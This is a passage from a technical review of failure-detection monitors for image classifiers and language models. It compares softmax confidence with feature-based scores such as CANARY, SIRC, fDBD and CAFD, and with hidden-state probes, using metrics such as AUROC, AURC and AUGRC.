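Traub and colleagues later rescored the convolutional-network results with AUGRC, the chance that a random input produces an undetected error at a randomly chosen coverage. On ordinary iWildCam pictures, AUGRC was 4.8% for MSP and 8.2% for ConfidNet. At the same accuracy, a perfect ranking would give 2.8% and a random one 11.9%.

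Switching from AURC to AUGRC replaced at least one of the top three methods, out of 13, on five of the six ordinary test sets. ConfidNet rose from ninth to sixth on CIFAR-10 but stayed last on iWildCam. No method consistently beat MSP under AUGRC either, so the main result of FD-Shifts does not depend on how heavily AURC penalizes confident errors. Averaging over dropout runs improved MSP in most tests.

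In their usual form, both metrics treat all errors as equally harmful. For a self-driving car, overlooking a pedestrian on the road is much worse than overlooking one on the pavement. *Unifying Evaluation of Machine Learning Safety Monitors* (Guerin, Ferreira and colleagues, 2022) proposes three measures that can account for such differences. The safety gain is the harm that the monitor prevents, the residual hazard is the harm that remains, and the availability cost is the useful work lost to the monitor's alarms.

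Suppose a classifier makes 100 predictions, ten of them wrong, and the monitor flags six errors and nine correct predictions. If all errors are equally harmful, and all false alarms are equally harmful, the safety gain is 0.06, the residual hazard 0.04 and the availability cost 0.09. The residual hazard is then the share of all predictions that are undetected errors, and AUGRC averages this share over thresholds. If one of the four missed errors would cause a serious accident, the residual hazard should be much higher, but AUROC, AURC and AUGRC would not change.

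### Medical images

Studies of medical images have come to similar conclusions. *Failure Detection in Medical Image Classification* (2022) compared monitors on a wide range of medical data sets, with images from 28 by 28 to 512 by 512 pixels. None of the advanced scores, including those computed from hidden layers, consistently beat softmax confidence. The study used the same classifier for different monitors wherever possible, so differences in classifier accuracy are unlikely to explain the result. But it did not test what happens when the data change.

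*Understanding Silent Failures in Medical Image Classification* (2023) studied that question on four biomedical data sets, using corrupted images, unseen forms of a disease and images from new clinics, whose scanners and procedures may differ. It calls a wrong prediction a silent failure if the monitor gives it high confidence, and argues that such failures are a major obstacle to using these systems in clinics.

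Unfamiliarity is not a reliable sign of failure in medicine either. *Comparative Benchmarking of Failure Detection Methods in Medical Image Segmentation* (2024) studied networks that outline organs or tumours. The networks handled some scans from changed sources well but failed on some ordinary scans, especially those of kidney tumours and Covid patients. An OOD detector would probably reject many of the scans the networks handled well and accept the ordinary ones they failed on.

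### Looking for extra information

*Interpretable Failure Detection with Human-Level Concepts* (2025) still describes MSP as the best score across a wide range of data sets and networks. Gogulapati named his 2026 system ShiftGuard because he originally wanted to protect classifiers against changes in the data, but he tested it only on ordinary CIFAR-10 pictures. Adding a feature distance did not help even on those. He wanted a statistical guarantee that at most 5% of the accepted predictions would be wrong. With 250 labelled pictures for setting the threshold, the combination of confidence, entropy and distance could not provide that guarantee. With 500 it could, but it accepted substantially fewer predictions than the confidence-based scores did.

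How a prediction responds to small changes in the input may also help detect errors. Kalita and Singh (2026), in *When Does Perturbation Consistency Add Information Beyond Softmax Confidence?*, applied six mild changes to each picture, including a rotation of two degrees and a slight blur. Their consistency score is high if the label stays the same and the confidence hardly changes. On ordinary pictures, the score detected errors less well than MSP in every family of models. Across 16 combinations of convolutional network and data set, its AUROC averaged 0.82, compared with 0.88 for MSP, and it took 8 to 15 times as long to compute.

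Their explanation starts from the margin $m$, the difference between the two largest logits. If a change to the picture moves the logits by the vector $\Delta$, the label can flip only if

$$m \le \sqrt{2}\,\lVert\Delta\rVert$$

If the logits are 5 for cat and 3 for dog, the margin is 2. The smallest change that can flip the label lowers the cat logit by 1 and raises the dog logit by 1, which is a movement of $\sqrt{2}$. Whether a label flips therefore depends partly on the margin, which the output already contains. Flips can add information only if right and wrong predictions with the same logits tend to move by different amounts. On ordinary pictures, the size of the movement barely separated right from wrong predictions with similar margins (AUROC 0.515).

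Likewise, a monitor that uses hidden features can improve on the output only if right and wrong predictions with the same output still differ in their features, so showing that errors have unusual features is not enough.

Noise was an exception to the negative results. On CIFAR-10 pictures with various kinds of noise, the consistency score's AUROC was 0.05 to 0.11 higher than the margin's. Noise made the networks very overconfident, with average confidence 38 percentage points above accuracy. Blurring a noisy picture removes some of the noise, so if the predicted label changes after blurring, the original label was probably a response to the noise rather than the object. A score based on blur alone reached an AUROC of 0.88, compared with 0.75 for the margin.

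But Kalita and Singh found that this gain did not carry over to unfamiliar changes. They compared a monitor trained on confidence and consistency with one trained on confidence alone. On noisy inputs, adding consistency raised the AUROC by 0.13 when the training data included labelled examples of the same kind of noise, but by 0.009 when the training data were clean. When the training data contained blur, weather and digital corruptions but no noise, the gain was 0.002. In the same test with blur held out, adding consistency lowered the AUROC by 0.046. A system in use would rarely have labelled examples of a change before it happened.

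### Why the classifier and the monitor can fail together

A monitor that uses a classifier's features can repeat the classifier's mistakes. Suppose a network learns to tell ducks from chickens, and 95% of the training birds photographed beside water are ducks. The network may learn to detect water instead of the bird's shape. It then labels a chicken beside a pond "duck" with high confidence. The features it computes for the chicken are those of a typical duck, so a distance monitor also accepts the label.

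Training a second network to predict errors doesn't solve the problem. If its only input is the water feature, the most it can learn is that "duck" is right 95% of the time when a picture contains water. At a farm where half the birds beside the pond are chickens, "duck" is right only half the time, but the feature and the monitor's score stay the same. Even training a copy of the classifier's encoder may not help, because the training pictures still do little to make the monitor use the bird's features.

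Some of the pictures that Jaeger and colleagues examined suggest a similar reliance on background. A CIFAR-100 network correctly classified two pictures of raccoons but gave them low confidence, even though the raccoons' faces were visible. On BREEDS, an entropy score gave low confidence to a dog in front of water. These examples are only suggestive, because the researchers chose the most extreme cases and did not test the effect of replacing the background. Several of the most confident errors were on ambiguous pictures, such as a woman wearing a scarf over a poncho, which could be classified as either "garment" or "accessory".

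Medical researchers look for such problems with maps of the image regions that influence a prediction. *When Should We Trust Medical Image Models?* (2026) uses these maps to examine confident errors that chest X-ray classifiers make on data from another hospital system. *Can saliency maps flag chest radiograph classifier errors at a new hospital?* (2026) tests whether the maps improve a monitor. It compares two monitors. Both use the classifier's margin and the disagreement among its predictions on altered copies of the image, and one also uses a score from the map.

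Kalita and Singh found a clearer case of consistent errors in OCTMNIST, a set of retinal scans. Nearly half of the training scans were normal and only 8% showed drusen (small deposits under the retina), but the test set contained equal numbers of all four classes. One network recognised only 12% of the scans with drusen, and its wrong predictions for them were as stable under small changes as its other predictions. The consistency monitor passed each altered scan through the same classifier, which repeated its mistake. Correcting the outputs for the different class frequencies raised the share of drusen scans recognised from 14% to 53% on average across the networks tested, so some of these errors came from the class frequencies the networks had learned in training.

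Deliberately manipulated inputs can be even harder to catch, because an attacker trying to cause a misclassification can also try to make the monitor miss it.

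## CANARY: what features add to softmax confidence

A feature score improves a monitor that already uses MSP only if it contains information MSP lacks. In October 2026, Shin and Kim measured how much different kinds of feature score add to MSP for image classifiers, and used the results to build a monitor called CANARY. CANARY leaves the classifier unchanged and almost never ranks errors worse than MSP does, but its average gains are small.

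### The directions that MSP misses

A small change in the penultimate features $h$ affects MSP only if it has a component along one particular direction. If $k$ is the predicted class and $w_j$ holds the final layer's weights for class $j$, that direction is the gradient

$$\nabla_h\, p_k = p_k\Big(w_k - \sum_j p_j w_j\Big)$$

ViT-B/16, the vision transformer that Shin and Kim use as their main example, has 768 penultimate-layer features, so MSP is locally insensitive to changes in 767 independent directions.

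The final layer can preserve all of this information in a network with 768 features, because ImageNet's 1,000 classes give it 1,000 logits. The information is then lost when MSP reduces those logits to one number, so the full set of logits could in principle provide anything that the features add to MSP. ResNet-50, by contrast, has 2,048 features, so there are at least 1,048 independent directions in which the features can change without affecting any logit.

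MSP's insensitivity to these directions is also only local. The gradient points in a different direction for each picture, and a larger step can change MSP even if it starts at right angles to the gradient. Shin and Kim therefore conclude only that a useful feature score must vary in directions that MSP misses, though most of those directions may have nothing to do with errors.

### Why good distance scores add little

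A score can detect errors well on its own and still add nothing to MSP. If MSP has an AUROC of 0.85, combining it with a second score that ranks inputs identically leaves the AUROC at 0.85. A weaker score, with an AUROC of 0.75, could raise the combined AUROC to about 0.89 if it were independent of MSP within both the correct and the incorrect predictions, and if each score were normally distributed with the same variance in both groups.

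Shin and Kim looked for this kind of independence by varying three choices in a feature score: which directions it keeps, how it measures distance, and whether it compares a picture with all training examples or only with those of the predicted class. For the scores on their own on ViT-B/16, the choice of comparison group mattered most, changing AUROC by 0.056, compared with 0.021 for the directions and 0.015 for the distance measure. When they combined the scores with MSP, the effect of the comparison group shrank to about 0.002 on every classifier.

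Shin and Kim's explanation is that most distances measure the separation between classes, which neural collapse sharpens and MSP already reflects. They call this overlap conditional redundancy.

The comparison group still mattered on ImageNet-A, a collection of unaltered photographs that classifiers tend to get wrong. There, comparing a picture with its predicted class improved on MSP for every classifier, while comparing it with all classes helped less and made the ViT-B/16 monitor worse.

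### How CANARY scores a prediction

CANARY first takes the training pictures that the classifier labels correctly and finds the principal components of their features, which are the directions of greatest variation. It removes the first 512 components from every feature vector. If $\mu$ is the average feature vector and the columns of $V$ are the 512 components, the remainder is the residual

$$r(x) = (I - VV^\top)(h - \mu)$$

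For ViT-B/16, the residual has 256 dimensions.

Suppose the training examples in a three-dimensional feature space lie close to a flat sheet. The first two components run along the sheet, and the residual is the height above or below it. If cats usually lie one unit above the sheet and dogs one unit below, a picture labelled "cat" that lies one unit below is at an ordinary distance from the sheet but in an unusual place for a cat.

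CANARY can detect this because it compares the residual only with those of training examples from the predicted class, measuring the distance $d$ to the 100th nearest. Shin and Kim chose nearest neighbours because the residuals have different distributions in different classifiers. On ViT-B/16, a Gaussian model with a separate covariance for each class detected errors about as well as nearest neighbours, with an AUROC of 0.748 against 0.747. On ConvNeXt-B, a convolutional network whose residuals include more extreme values, nearest neighbours did better, with an AUROC of 0.771 against 0.746.

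The distance and MSP are on different scales, so CANARY converts both to percentiles among correctly classified validation pictures. The MSP percentile $s_m$ is the share of these pictures whose MSP is no higher than the new picture's. The feature percentile $s_r$ is the share whose distance is larger. High values are reassuring in both cases. The final score is

$$S = w \ln s_m + (1-w)\ln s_r$$

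where the weight $w$ is the one that gives the best AUROC on ordinary labelled validation pictures. The logarithm makes a fall from 0.10 to 0.05 cost as much as a fall from 1 to 0.5, so very unusual features count heavily.

The table shows two predictions scored with different weights.

| Prediction | MSP percentile | Feature percentile | Score, $w = 0.7$ | Score, $w = 0.95$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
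| A | 0.60 | 0.05 | −1.26 | −0.64 |
| B | 0.45 | 0.50 | −0.77 | −0.79 |

MSP alone ranks A as more reliable. A's unusual features reverse the order when MSP has a weight of 0.7, but not when it has a weight of 0.95.

Removing the principal components made little difference to detection. On the transformer Swin-B, the combined score's AUROC varied by less than 0.001 whether Shin and Kim removed no components, 512, or some number in between, compared with CANARY's total gain over MSP of 0.008. Shin and Kim explain that the removed components carry information about class separation, which adds nothing once MSP is in the score. This fits the redundancy argument, but it also means that detection doesn't require the removal, and a nearest-neighbour distance within the predicted class works about as well on the full features. Removing the components does save memory, and the stored residuals for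 ViT-B/16 take up about 0.6 gigabytes.

### SIRC, an earlier combination

CANARY's closest predecessor had a different purpose. Xia and Bouganis (2022), in *Augmenting Softmax Information for Selective Classification with Out-of-Distribution Data*, wanted a monitor that rejects both misclassified pictures and pictures from unfamiliar classes. Their method, SIRC, keeps MSP as the main score and lowers it when a second score $s$ from the features is unusually low:

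$$C = -(1-\text{MSP})\big(1+e^{-b(s-a)}\big)$$

They set $a$ to three standard deviations below the average of $s$ on familiar pictures, and $b$ to one divided by the standard deviation. Suppose a prediction has an MSP of 0.9. If $s$ is average, the exponential is 0.05 and $C$ is −0.105. If $s$ is three standard deviations below average, the exponential is 1 and $C$ falls to −0.2, the same as for a picture with average $s$ and an MSP of 0.81. For most familiar pictures, the exponential is so small that SIRC ranks them almost exactly as MSP does.

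One version of $s$ is the magnitude of the feature vector. Another is the negative of a residual's magnitude, so a large residual gives a low score. Xia and Bouganis did not expect either version to detect misclassifications, because neither depends on the final layer, which chooses between classes.

Xia and Bouganis confirmed this for a ResNet-50 trained on 200 ImageNet classes. For detecting errors on ordinary pictures, the residual score alone had an AUROC of 0.476, slightly worse than chance. MSP had 0.904, and so did the combination of the two. For separating unfamiliar pictures from correctly classified ones, the combination raised the average AUROC from 0.910 to 0.926. SIRC's features therefore added information about unfamiliar classes but practically none about ordinary errors.

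SIRC uses only the size of the residual, so it gives the same score to pictures one unit above and one unit below the sheet. CANARY also uses the residual's position relative to the predicted class.

### Results on changed pictures

Shin and Kim tested CANARY on five ImageNet classifiers, using three variants of the dataset. ImageNet-C provides 75 tests, from 15 artificial corruptions at five strengths each. ImageNet-R, which contains paintings, cartoons and other renditions, and ImageNet-A add one test each, for a total of 77 per classifier and 385 in all.

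The table gives e-AURC (lower is better), averaged over the 77 tests and multiplied by 1,000. The second column shows how well MSP ranked errors on ordinary pictures.

| Classifier | AUROC of MSP, ordinary pictures | CANARY's weight on MSP | e-AURC, MSP | e-AURC, SIRC with residual | e-AURC, CANARY |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B/16 | 0.878 | 0.95 | 58.2 | 60.1 | 57.8 |
| ResNet-50 | 0.876 | 0.95 | 82.3 | 81.2 | 81.3 |
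| ConvNeXt-B | 0.871 | 0.80 | 61.4 | 59.3 | 56.9 |
| Swin-B | 0.861 | 0.80 | 74.2 | 69.7 | 66.6 |
| EfficientNet-B4 | 0.848 | 0.70 | 87.5 | 83.1 | 78.0 |

CANARY had a lower average than all 19 other monitors on four of the classifiers and practically tied with SIRC on ResNet-50. It matched or beat MSP in 382 of the 385 tests by e-AURC and in 379 by AUROC, and its largest AUROC loss was 0.0002. SIRC with the residual matched or beat MSP in 289 tests by e-AURC, and its largest AUROC loss was 0.039.

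The practical gains are small. The average error rate among accepted predictions fell by about 0.95 percentage points on EfficientNet-B4 and by 0.04 points on ViT-B/16. AUGRC fell from 15.5% to 15.3% on EfficientNet-B4.

The evidence is also less varied than the number of successful tests suggests. Of the 385 tests, 375 use artificial corruptions, and slightly and heavily blurred versions of the same pictures are not independent tests. A weight of 0.95 keeps the monitor close to MSP, so large losses are unlikely on ViT-B/16 and ResNet-50 whatever the features contribute.

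Most of the competing feature-based methods do not use MSP, so part of CANARY's lead over them may come from including it. Shin and Kim made a fairer comparison by using CANARY's formula to combine MSP with one other feature score, which measures how poorly a set of principal components reconstructs the features. This combination was worse than MSP alone on ViT-B/16 and ResNet-50. On Swin-B, it was better than MSP alone but worse than CANARY. On DINOv2, the self-supervised model, it was better than CANARY, with an AUROC of 0.855 against 0.854. They did not combine the strongest competing feature-based methods with MSP in this way.

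One of those rivals, Trust Score, matched or beat MSP on its own in 130 of the 385 tests by e-AURC, but in only 17 by AUROC. On Swin-B, its average e-AURC was about 67, close to CANARY's. Since e-AURC penalizes confident errors most, Trust Score may have caught some of the errors where MSP was highest, even though it ranked predictions slightly less well overall.

### Renditions and new photographs

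CANARY's largest gains over MSP came on ImageNet-R and on ObjectNet, a separately collected set of photographs that Shin and Kim kept for a further test. But fDBD, another feature-based monitor, often did better there. It estimates how far a picture's features lie from the boundaries between classes. The table again shows e-AURC multiplied by 1,000.

| Classifier | ImageNet-R, MSP | ImageNet-R, CANARY | ImageNet-R, fDBD | ObjectNet, MSP | ObjectNet, CANARY | ObjectNet, fDBD |
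|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B/16 | 114.6 | 113.5 | 94.1 | 103.2 | 103.2 | 108.0 |
| ResNet-50 | 126.9 | 121.4 | 107.7 | 120.1 | 118.4 | 117.7 |
| ConvNeXt-B | 109.3 | 91.8 | 78.7 | 106.5 | 95.8 | 94.7 |
| Swin-B | 128.3 | 102.4 | 91.7 | 134.1 | 113.3 | 104.5 |
| EfficientNet-B4 | 140.4 | 108.9 | 100.4 | 129.3 | 110.1 | 113.5 |

On ImageNet-R, fDBD outperformed CANARY with every classifier. With ViT-B/16, fDBD improved on MSP by 20.5 and CANARY improved on it by only 1.1, so CANARY missed most of the possible improvement. On ObjectNet, a version of the Mahalanobis distance did best with ConvNeXt-B and Swin-B.

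It is less clear how much of fDBD's advantage comes from the features. The distance from $h$ to the boundary between the predicted class $k$ and another class $j$ is

$$\frac{z_k - z_j}{\lVert w_k - w_j\rVert}$$

which depends on the picture only through two logits. Some of the advantage may therefore come from using the logits better than MSP does.

fDBD was also less reliable. It matched or beat MSP by e-AURC in only 53 of the 385 tests, and in its worst case lowered AUROC by 0.066. CANARY is the safer choice for someone who does not know how the pictures will change. Someone who expects drawings and paintings might prefer fDBD.

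Two other methods scored slightly higher than CANARY in some tests outside its main ones. On corrupted images with two CIFAR-100 classifiers, fDBD had average AUROCs of 0.801 and 0.800, against 0.796 and 0.788 for CANARY. The residual distance alone was barely better than chance on these networks, with an AUROC of about 0.55 to 0.57, so it had little to add. On DINOv2, SIRC using the size of the feature vector scored 0.855, against 0.854 for CANARY.

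Changing the weight cannot help when a wrong prediction has both high confidence and features typical of the wrong class, as with the chicken labelled "duck" because it stood beside a pond. Shin and Kim call this a main limitation and suggest adding information from outside the residual, such as boundary distances or the raw image.

### Weak confidence leaves more to gain

CANARY helped most where MSP was weakest. Across the five main classifiers, the gain in e-AURC rises from 0.4 to 9.5 as the AUROC of MSP on ordinary pictures falls from 0.878 to 0.848. Shin and Kim call this the headroom law, and they propose using MSP's result on ordinary pictures to predict how much CANARY will help after a change.

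The researchers compared two copies of ViT-B/16 that had been fine-tuned differently, to check whether the pattern was only a difference between network designs. With one copy, MSP had an AUROC of 0.878, and CANARY raised the average AUROC on changed pictures by 0.0008. With the other, MSP had an AUROC of 0.865, and the gain was 0.0042. The design therefore cannot be the only cause, but different fine-tuning can also change the features, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of MSP's quality.

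The law describes only CANARY's gains, and a better monitor could achieve more. MSP ranked ordinary errors well on ViT-B/16, but fDBD greatly improved on it for ImageNet-R.

A weak MSP can also have a simpler remedy that needs no hidden features. Cattelan and Silva (2023), in *How to Fix a Broken Confidence Estimator*, tested ways to compute a better confidence score from the logits of 84 ImageNet classifiers. One of the best subtracts the average logit $\bar z$ from every logit, divides by the overall size of the result, and uses the largest value as the confidence score:

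$$c = \max_k \frac{z_k - \bar z}{\lVert z - \bar z\rVert_p}$$

The number $p$ determines how strongly large logits dominate the measure of size, and a small labelled set is enough to choose it.

Suppose a classifier has three classes and gives one picture logits of 12, 8 and 0, and another logits of 3, 0 and 0. MSP is 0.98 for the first and 0.91 for the second. With $p = 2$, the new scores are 0.62 and 0.82, so the order reverses. The first picture had a high MSP mainly because its logits were on a larger scale, although its top two logits were relatively close.

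With this adjustment, EfficientNet-V2-XL could accept 55.3% of pictures at an error rate of 2%. Galil and colleagues had found no MSP threshold that gave this otherwise accurate classifier more than 95% accuracy on the predictions it accepted. After such adjustments, each of the 84 classifiers' performance with a reject option depended almost entirely on its accuracy. The gains also persisted when the data changed.

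Shin and Kim did not include Cattelan and Silva's method among the 19 they compared with CANARY. CANARY's largest gains came with classifiers whose MSP ranked errors poorly, a problem that Cattelan and Silva's method addresses using only logits. Some of CANARY's gain on EfficientNet-B4 may therefore be achievable without hidden features. Adding CANARY's feature percentile to Cattelan and Silva's confidence score would show how much the features still contribute.

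### When adding a distance makes things worse

In his ShiftGuard study of November 2026, Gogulapati had much less success with a simple distance. On CIFAR-10, his logistic regression using the distance had an AUROC of 0.881, compared with 0.923 for MSP. When he resampled the test images, the 95% interval for the drop was 0.035 to 0.049, so an unlucky choice of images probably didn't cause it. But he used only one dataset and one training run, and another run might give a different result.

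Most of the loss came from the predictions that the monitor trusted most. The table shows how many of the 708 errors in 10,000 pictures were among the accepted predictions.

| Share of predictions accepted | Errors accepted, MSP | Errors accepted, MSP with entropy and distance |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 8 | 34 |
| 70% | 43 | 111 |
| 80% | 98 | 171 |
| 90% | 283 | 286 |

A combination that ignored the distance would have avoided this loss, so the result reflects how Gogulapati combined the scores as well as the distance itself. The rank correlation between the distance and MSP was only about 0.39, so the distance was not just a copy of MSP. Gogulapati suggests that much of what it added was noise.

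He also suggests, without testing it, that the scale of MSP made the noise more harmful. Most predictions had an MSP very close to 1, but a few low values raised the standard deviation to 0.074. The difference between 0.999 and 0.9999 can matter for the ranking, but it is only about 0.01 standard deviations, so a tiny random difference in distance can outweigh it in a weighted sum.

CANARY's percentiles reduce this problem by spreading out the crowded values near 1. Unlike the logistic regression, CANARY also chooses its weight to maximise AUROC. It had far more errors to learn from, because EfficientNet-B4 misclassifies about 8,650 of ImageNet's 50,000 validation pictures, while the regression had 76 errors. These differences and the choice of distance could explain why CANARY's combination was nearly harmless and the regression's was not, but neither study tested them separately.

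### Influential features in CAFD

A study from May 2026 seems to give a more favourable view of distances. Abbasishahkoo, Dadkhah and Briand (2026), in *CAFD*, built a monitor that helps testers decide which unlabelled pictures to check first. It is a logistic regression that predicts whether the classifier is wrong, using three kinds of information:

- the classifier's output, including the predicted class, the probabilities, the logits and an uncertainty score with the same formula as Doctor's
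- the share of nearby training examples that have the predicted label, with closer examples counting more
- concepts that appear in the picture, such as objects or backgrounds

For the second item, the method finds the $K$ training examples with the closest penultimate features and computes

$$P(x) = \frac{\sum_{i=1}^{K} e^{-\lVert h-h_i\rVert^2/\tau}\,\mathbb{1}[y_i=\hat y]}{\sum_{i=1}^{K} e^{-\lVert h-h_i\rVert^2/\tau}}$$

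where $\hat y$ is the predicted label, $h_i$ and $y_i$ are the features and true label of neighbour $i$, and $\tau$ controls how quickly the influence of a neighbour falls with distance. If three neighbours of a picture labelled "cat" have weights of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and only the last is a dog, the support for "cat" is 0.8.

The concepts come from CLIP, a model that matches pictures with text. For each concept, CAFD calculates a failure ratio, which is the fraction of training pictures containing that concept that the classifier misclassified. If 200 training pictures contain snow and the classifier misclassified 30 of them, the failure ratio for snow is 0.15. The monitor receives the failure ratios of the ten concepts that best match the new picture.

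Abbasishahkoo and colleagues judged the monitor by how many distinct faults it found. They grouped misclassified pictures with similar visual features and counted each group as one fault. The table shows the number of faults found when testers could check only 1% of the test pictures, as a share of the most they could have found.

| Data | CAFD | Best rival | MSP |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 0.75 | 0.68 | 0.55 |
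| CIFAR-100 | 0.78 | 0.68 | 0.65 |
| ImageNet | 0.81 | 0.76 | 0.74 |

With a budget of 1% of the ImageNet pictures, or 500 pictures, CAFD found about 405 distinct faults and MSP about 370. CAFD also found the most faults at every larger budget tested, up to 12%.

The concept ratios and the neighbour score had the largest coefficients in the regression, and Abbasishahkoo and colleagues conclude that they were the most influential inputs. But an input can have a large coefficient without improving the ranking when added to the others. In the ShiftGuard regression, with both inputs on the same scale, the coefficient was 0.59 for the distance and 0.77 for MSP, yet adding the distance made the ranking worse. The CAFD study gives no fault-detection results without the neighbour score, so the score's separate contribution is unknown.

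The measure of success also differs from AUROC. Ten misclassified pictures of the same kind count as one fault, so a monitor can score better by choosing a greater variety of errors, even if it doesn't rank wrong predictions above right ones any better. This measure is useful for testers, who want to find different problems with a limited budget. But a better score is weaker evidence than a higher AUROC that distances would help a system decide which individual predictions to accept.

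### Comparing predictions with similar confidence

A more direct way to measure what features add to confidence is to compare right and wrong predictions that have about the same confidence. *Does VGGT Know What It Does Not Know?* (2026) did this for VGGT, a 3D vision network, by dividing image pairs into four groups according to the network's confidence. Within each group, confidence was close to chance at predicting which pairs the network would fail on, but a probe trained on the network's features did better than chance.

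This is clear evidence that the features contained information beyond that confidence score. But VGGT estimates a scene's geometry rather than choosing a class, and its confidence predicted failure only weakly within these groups. A similar probe might add much less to the MSP of an image classifier.

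## Language models: predicting wrong answers from hidden states

A language model writes text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. Several research groups have trained monitors on its hidden states to predict whether its answers are wrong. Like CANARY on image classifiers, these monitors should be judged by whether they add information that the output doesn't already provide. A language model's output gives a monitor more information than an image classifier's does, including the text of the answer, the probability of each token, and the model's answers when it is asked the same question again.

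### Multiple-choice and open-ended answers

A language model that answers a multiple-choice question with a letter works much like an image classifier. Its final layer turns the last hidden state into a logit for every token in the vocabulary. Applying softmax to the logits for A, B, C and D alone gives four class probabilities, and the largest is the MSP.

Unlike an image class such as "cat", the letter of a multiple-choice answer has no fixed meaning. B may be a virus in one question and a king in the next. Measuring how far a new answer lies from the average of earlier "B" answers would therefore make little sense, so most monitors for language models compare correct answers with wrong ones instead.

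Open-ended answers have no fixed list of classes. A model asked for the capital of Australia might write "Canberra" with a probability of 0.5 and "The capital is Canberra" with a probability of 0.4. Neither probability is high, although the two responses give the same answer and have a combined probability of 0.9. Researchers therefore often sample several responses and check whether they agree in meaning. Researchers who use hidden states must also choose which token's hidden state to read. In *LLMs Know More Than They Show*, Orgad, Toker and colleagues (2025) read the hidden states of the tokens that state the answer, such as "Canberra" in a longer sentence, and detected errors better than existing methods did.

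Their monitor is a linear classifier, or linear probe. For a hidden state $h$, a typical probe computes

$$P(\text{wrong} \mid h) = \sigma(w^\top h + b)$$

where $\sigma$ is the sigmoid function. The probe learns the weights $w$ and the offset $b$ from answers labelled right or wrong. With two features, weights of −1 and 0.5 and an offset of 0.5, a hidden state of (2, 1) gives an error probability of 0.27, and (0, 1) gives 0.73.

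Hidden states do not necessarily contain a sign of error. *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026) contrasts correctness with the choice between refusing to answer and making something up. The model's own computation determines that choice, so its hidden states must encode it. Whether an answer is correct also depends on the world, and the model may have no representation of its correctness.

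### Starting from a strong output monitor

Li, Ma and Wang (2026), in *Detecting Errors in Large Language Model Responses*, measured what hidden states add to other information. They trained a monitor on all the information they could get without looking inside the model, then added a hidden-state probe and recorded the change in AUROC.

The study used two cybersecurity tasks. In the open-ended task, the model reads the name and description of an attack technique or software weakness and must recall its identifier from a public catalogue. A response counts as wrong if it contains an identifier that does not exist. For example, if the right answer is CWE-79 (cross-site scripting) and the model answers CWE-89 (SQL injection), the response still counts as correct because CWE-89 exists. This task therefore measures how well invented identifiers can be detected, not wrong answers in general. In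 the multiple-choice task, the model picks one of four options, and any choice other than the reference answer is wrong.

The output monitor combines five kinds of information.

| Information | Open-ended recall | Multiple choice |
|---|---|---|
| Answer | The identifiers | The chosen letter |
| Form | Length, layout, number and position of identifiers | Option lengths and shared words |
| Text | The full response | The text of the chosen option |
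| Confidence | Token probabilities, agreement among samples, stated confidence | Probabilities of the four letters, agreement among samples |
| Prompt | The prompt | The question and all options |

Five logistic regressions each predict errors from one kind of information, and another combines their predictions. The combining regression is fitted on examples that the first five were not trained on, so it doesn't give too much weight to one that memorised its training data. The full monitor works the same way but adds a sixth prediction, from a probe on a layer about 70% of the way through the network. This design resembles the meta-models that Chen and colleagues trained on image classifiers.

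Li and colleagues tested Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B, two small open-weight models from 2024. The table gives AUROC for detecting errors.

| Model and task | Output monitor | Hidden states alone | Both | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, open-ended recall | 0.9889 | 0.9438 | 0.9905 | 0.0016 |
| Llama, open-ended recall | 0.9712 | 0.9148 | 0.9752 | 0.0040 |
| Qwen, multiple choice | 0.8198 | 0.8292 | 0.8487 | 0.0289 |
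| Llama, multiple choice | 0.7465 | 0.7916 | 0.8061 | 0.0596 |

All four gains have 95% confidence intervals above zero. For Qwen's multiple-choice answers, using hidden states increases the number of correctly ordered pairs by about three in every hundred, where each pair has one right and one wrong answer.

### Why the better probe added less

The probe detected errors much better in open-ended recall than in multiple choice, but it improved on the output monitor far less in open-ended recall, mainly because that monitor was already nearly perfect. Qwen's output monitor had an AUROC of 0.9889, so the largest possible gain was 0.0111. The gains on the two tasks are much more similar when measured as a share of the remaining gap to a perfect AUROC. Adding hidden states closed about 14% of that gap for both models on open-ended recall, and 16% for Qwen and 24% for Llama on multiple choice.

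The output monitor did so well because the identifier alone revealed most errors. A regression given only the identifiers in Qwen's responses reached 0.9826. The training and test sets had no prompts in common, but the same invented identifier could appear in both, so a monitor could learn which identifiers were invented. The probe could have done this too, since it read the hidden states of the identifier tokens. These results don't measure how well either monitor would work on identifiers absent from its training data.

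A better probe hardly changed the result. Li and colleagues rewrote each identifier as a separate statement that it exists in the catalogue, and trained a probe on the model's hidden states for those statements. The probe's own AUROC rose from 0.9438 to 0.9780, but its gain over the output monitor rose only from 0.0016 to 0.0043.

On multiple choice, the kind of probe mattered more. Qwen's gain was between 0.023 and 0.029 with linear probes and boosted trees. A network with three hidden layers added only 0.0045, and the interval included zero. The network may have had too little data, because Qwen made only 318 errors on 1,750 questions and each hidden state has 3,584 features.

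### How the baseline changes the gain

The measured gain from adding hidden states depends heavily on the baseline monitor. When Li and colleagues removed the confidence information from Qwen's multiple-choice monitor, its AUROC fell from 0.820 to 0.568. Adding hidden states then raised the AUROC by 0.257, about nine times the gain they gave the full monitor. But the resulting AUROC of 0.825 was still below the 0.849 reached with both confidence information and hidden states. A study that used only the weaker monitor as its baseline would therefore have reported a much larger benefit.

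The same result suggests that hidden states could replace repeated sampling. The monitor with hidden states but no confidence information did slightly better than the complete output monitor. Reading a hidden state takes one pass through the model, while checking agreement requires several responses. However, the experiment removed the letter probabilities together with the agreement scores, so it doesn't show whether hidden states can replace sampling when the letter probabilities are available.

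For Qwen, a monitor that used only the confidence information had an AUROC about 0.006 higher than the complete output monitor, which combined all five kinds of information. Hidden states added about 0.023 over the confidence-only monitor, compared with about 0.029 over the complete one.

About a third of Llama's larger gain from hidden states came from information that was also in the visible text of its responses. Qwen usually answered with a single letter, but Llama typically wrote several hundred characters of explanation, which the original output monitor did not use. Adding the full response raised the monitor's score for Llama from 0.747 to 0.769 and reduced the gain from hidden states to 0.039. Qwen's gain hardly changed.

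The gain from hidden states may also differ between models. In *Architecture Determines Observability of Transformers*, Carmichael (2026) found that controlling for output confidence removed an average of 60.3% of the signal in hidden-state probes across 14 models, and that how much remained depended on the model's architecture and training. *Confidence Without Cause* (2026) predicted whether a model's answers to physics problems were sensitive to misleading shortcuts, not whether they were correct. Adding hidden states raised AUROC from 0.705 to 0.772, but with only 135 groups of related problems, the gain was uncertain and its interval just included zero.

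### A direction for correctness

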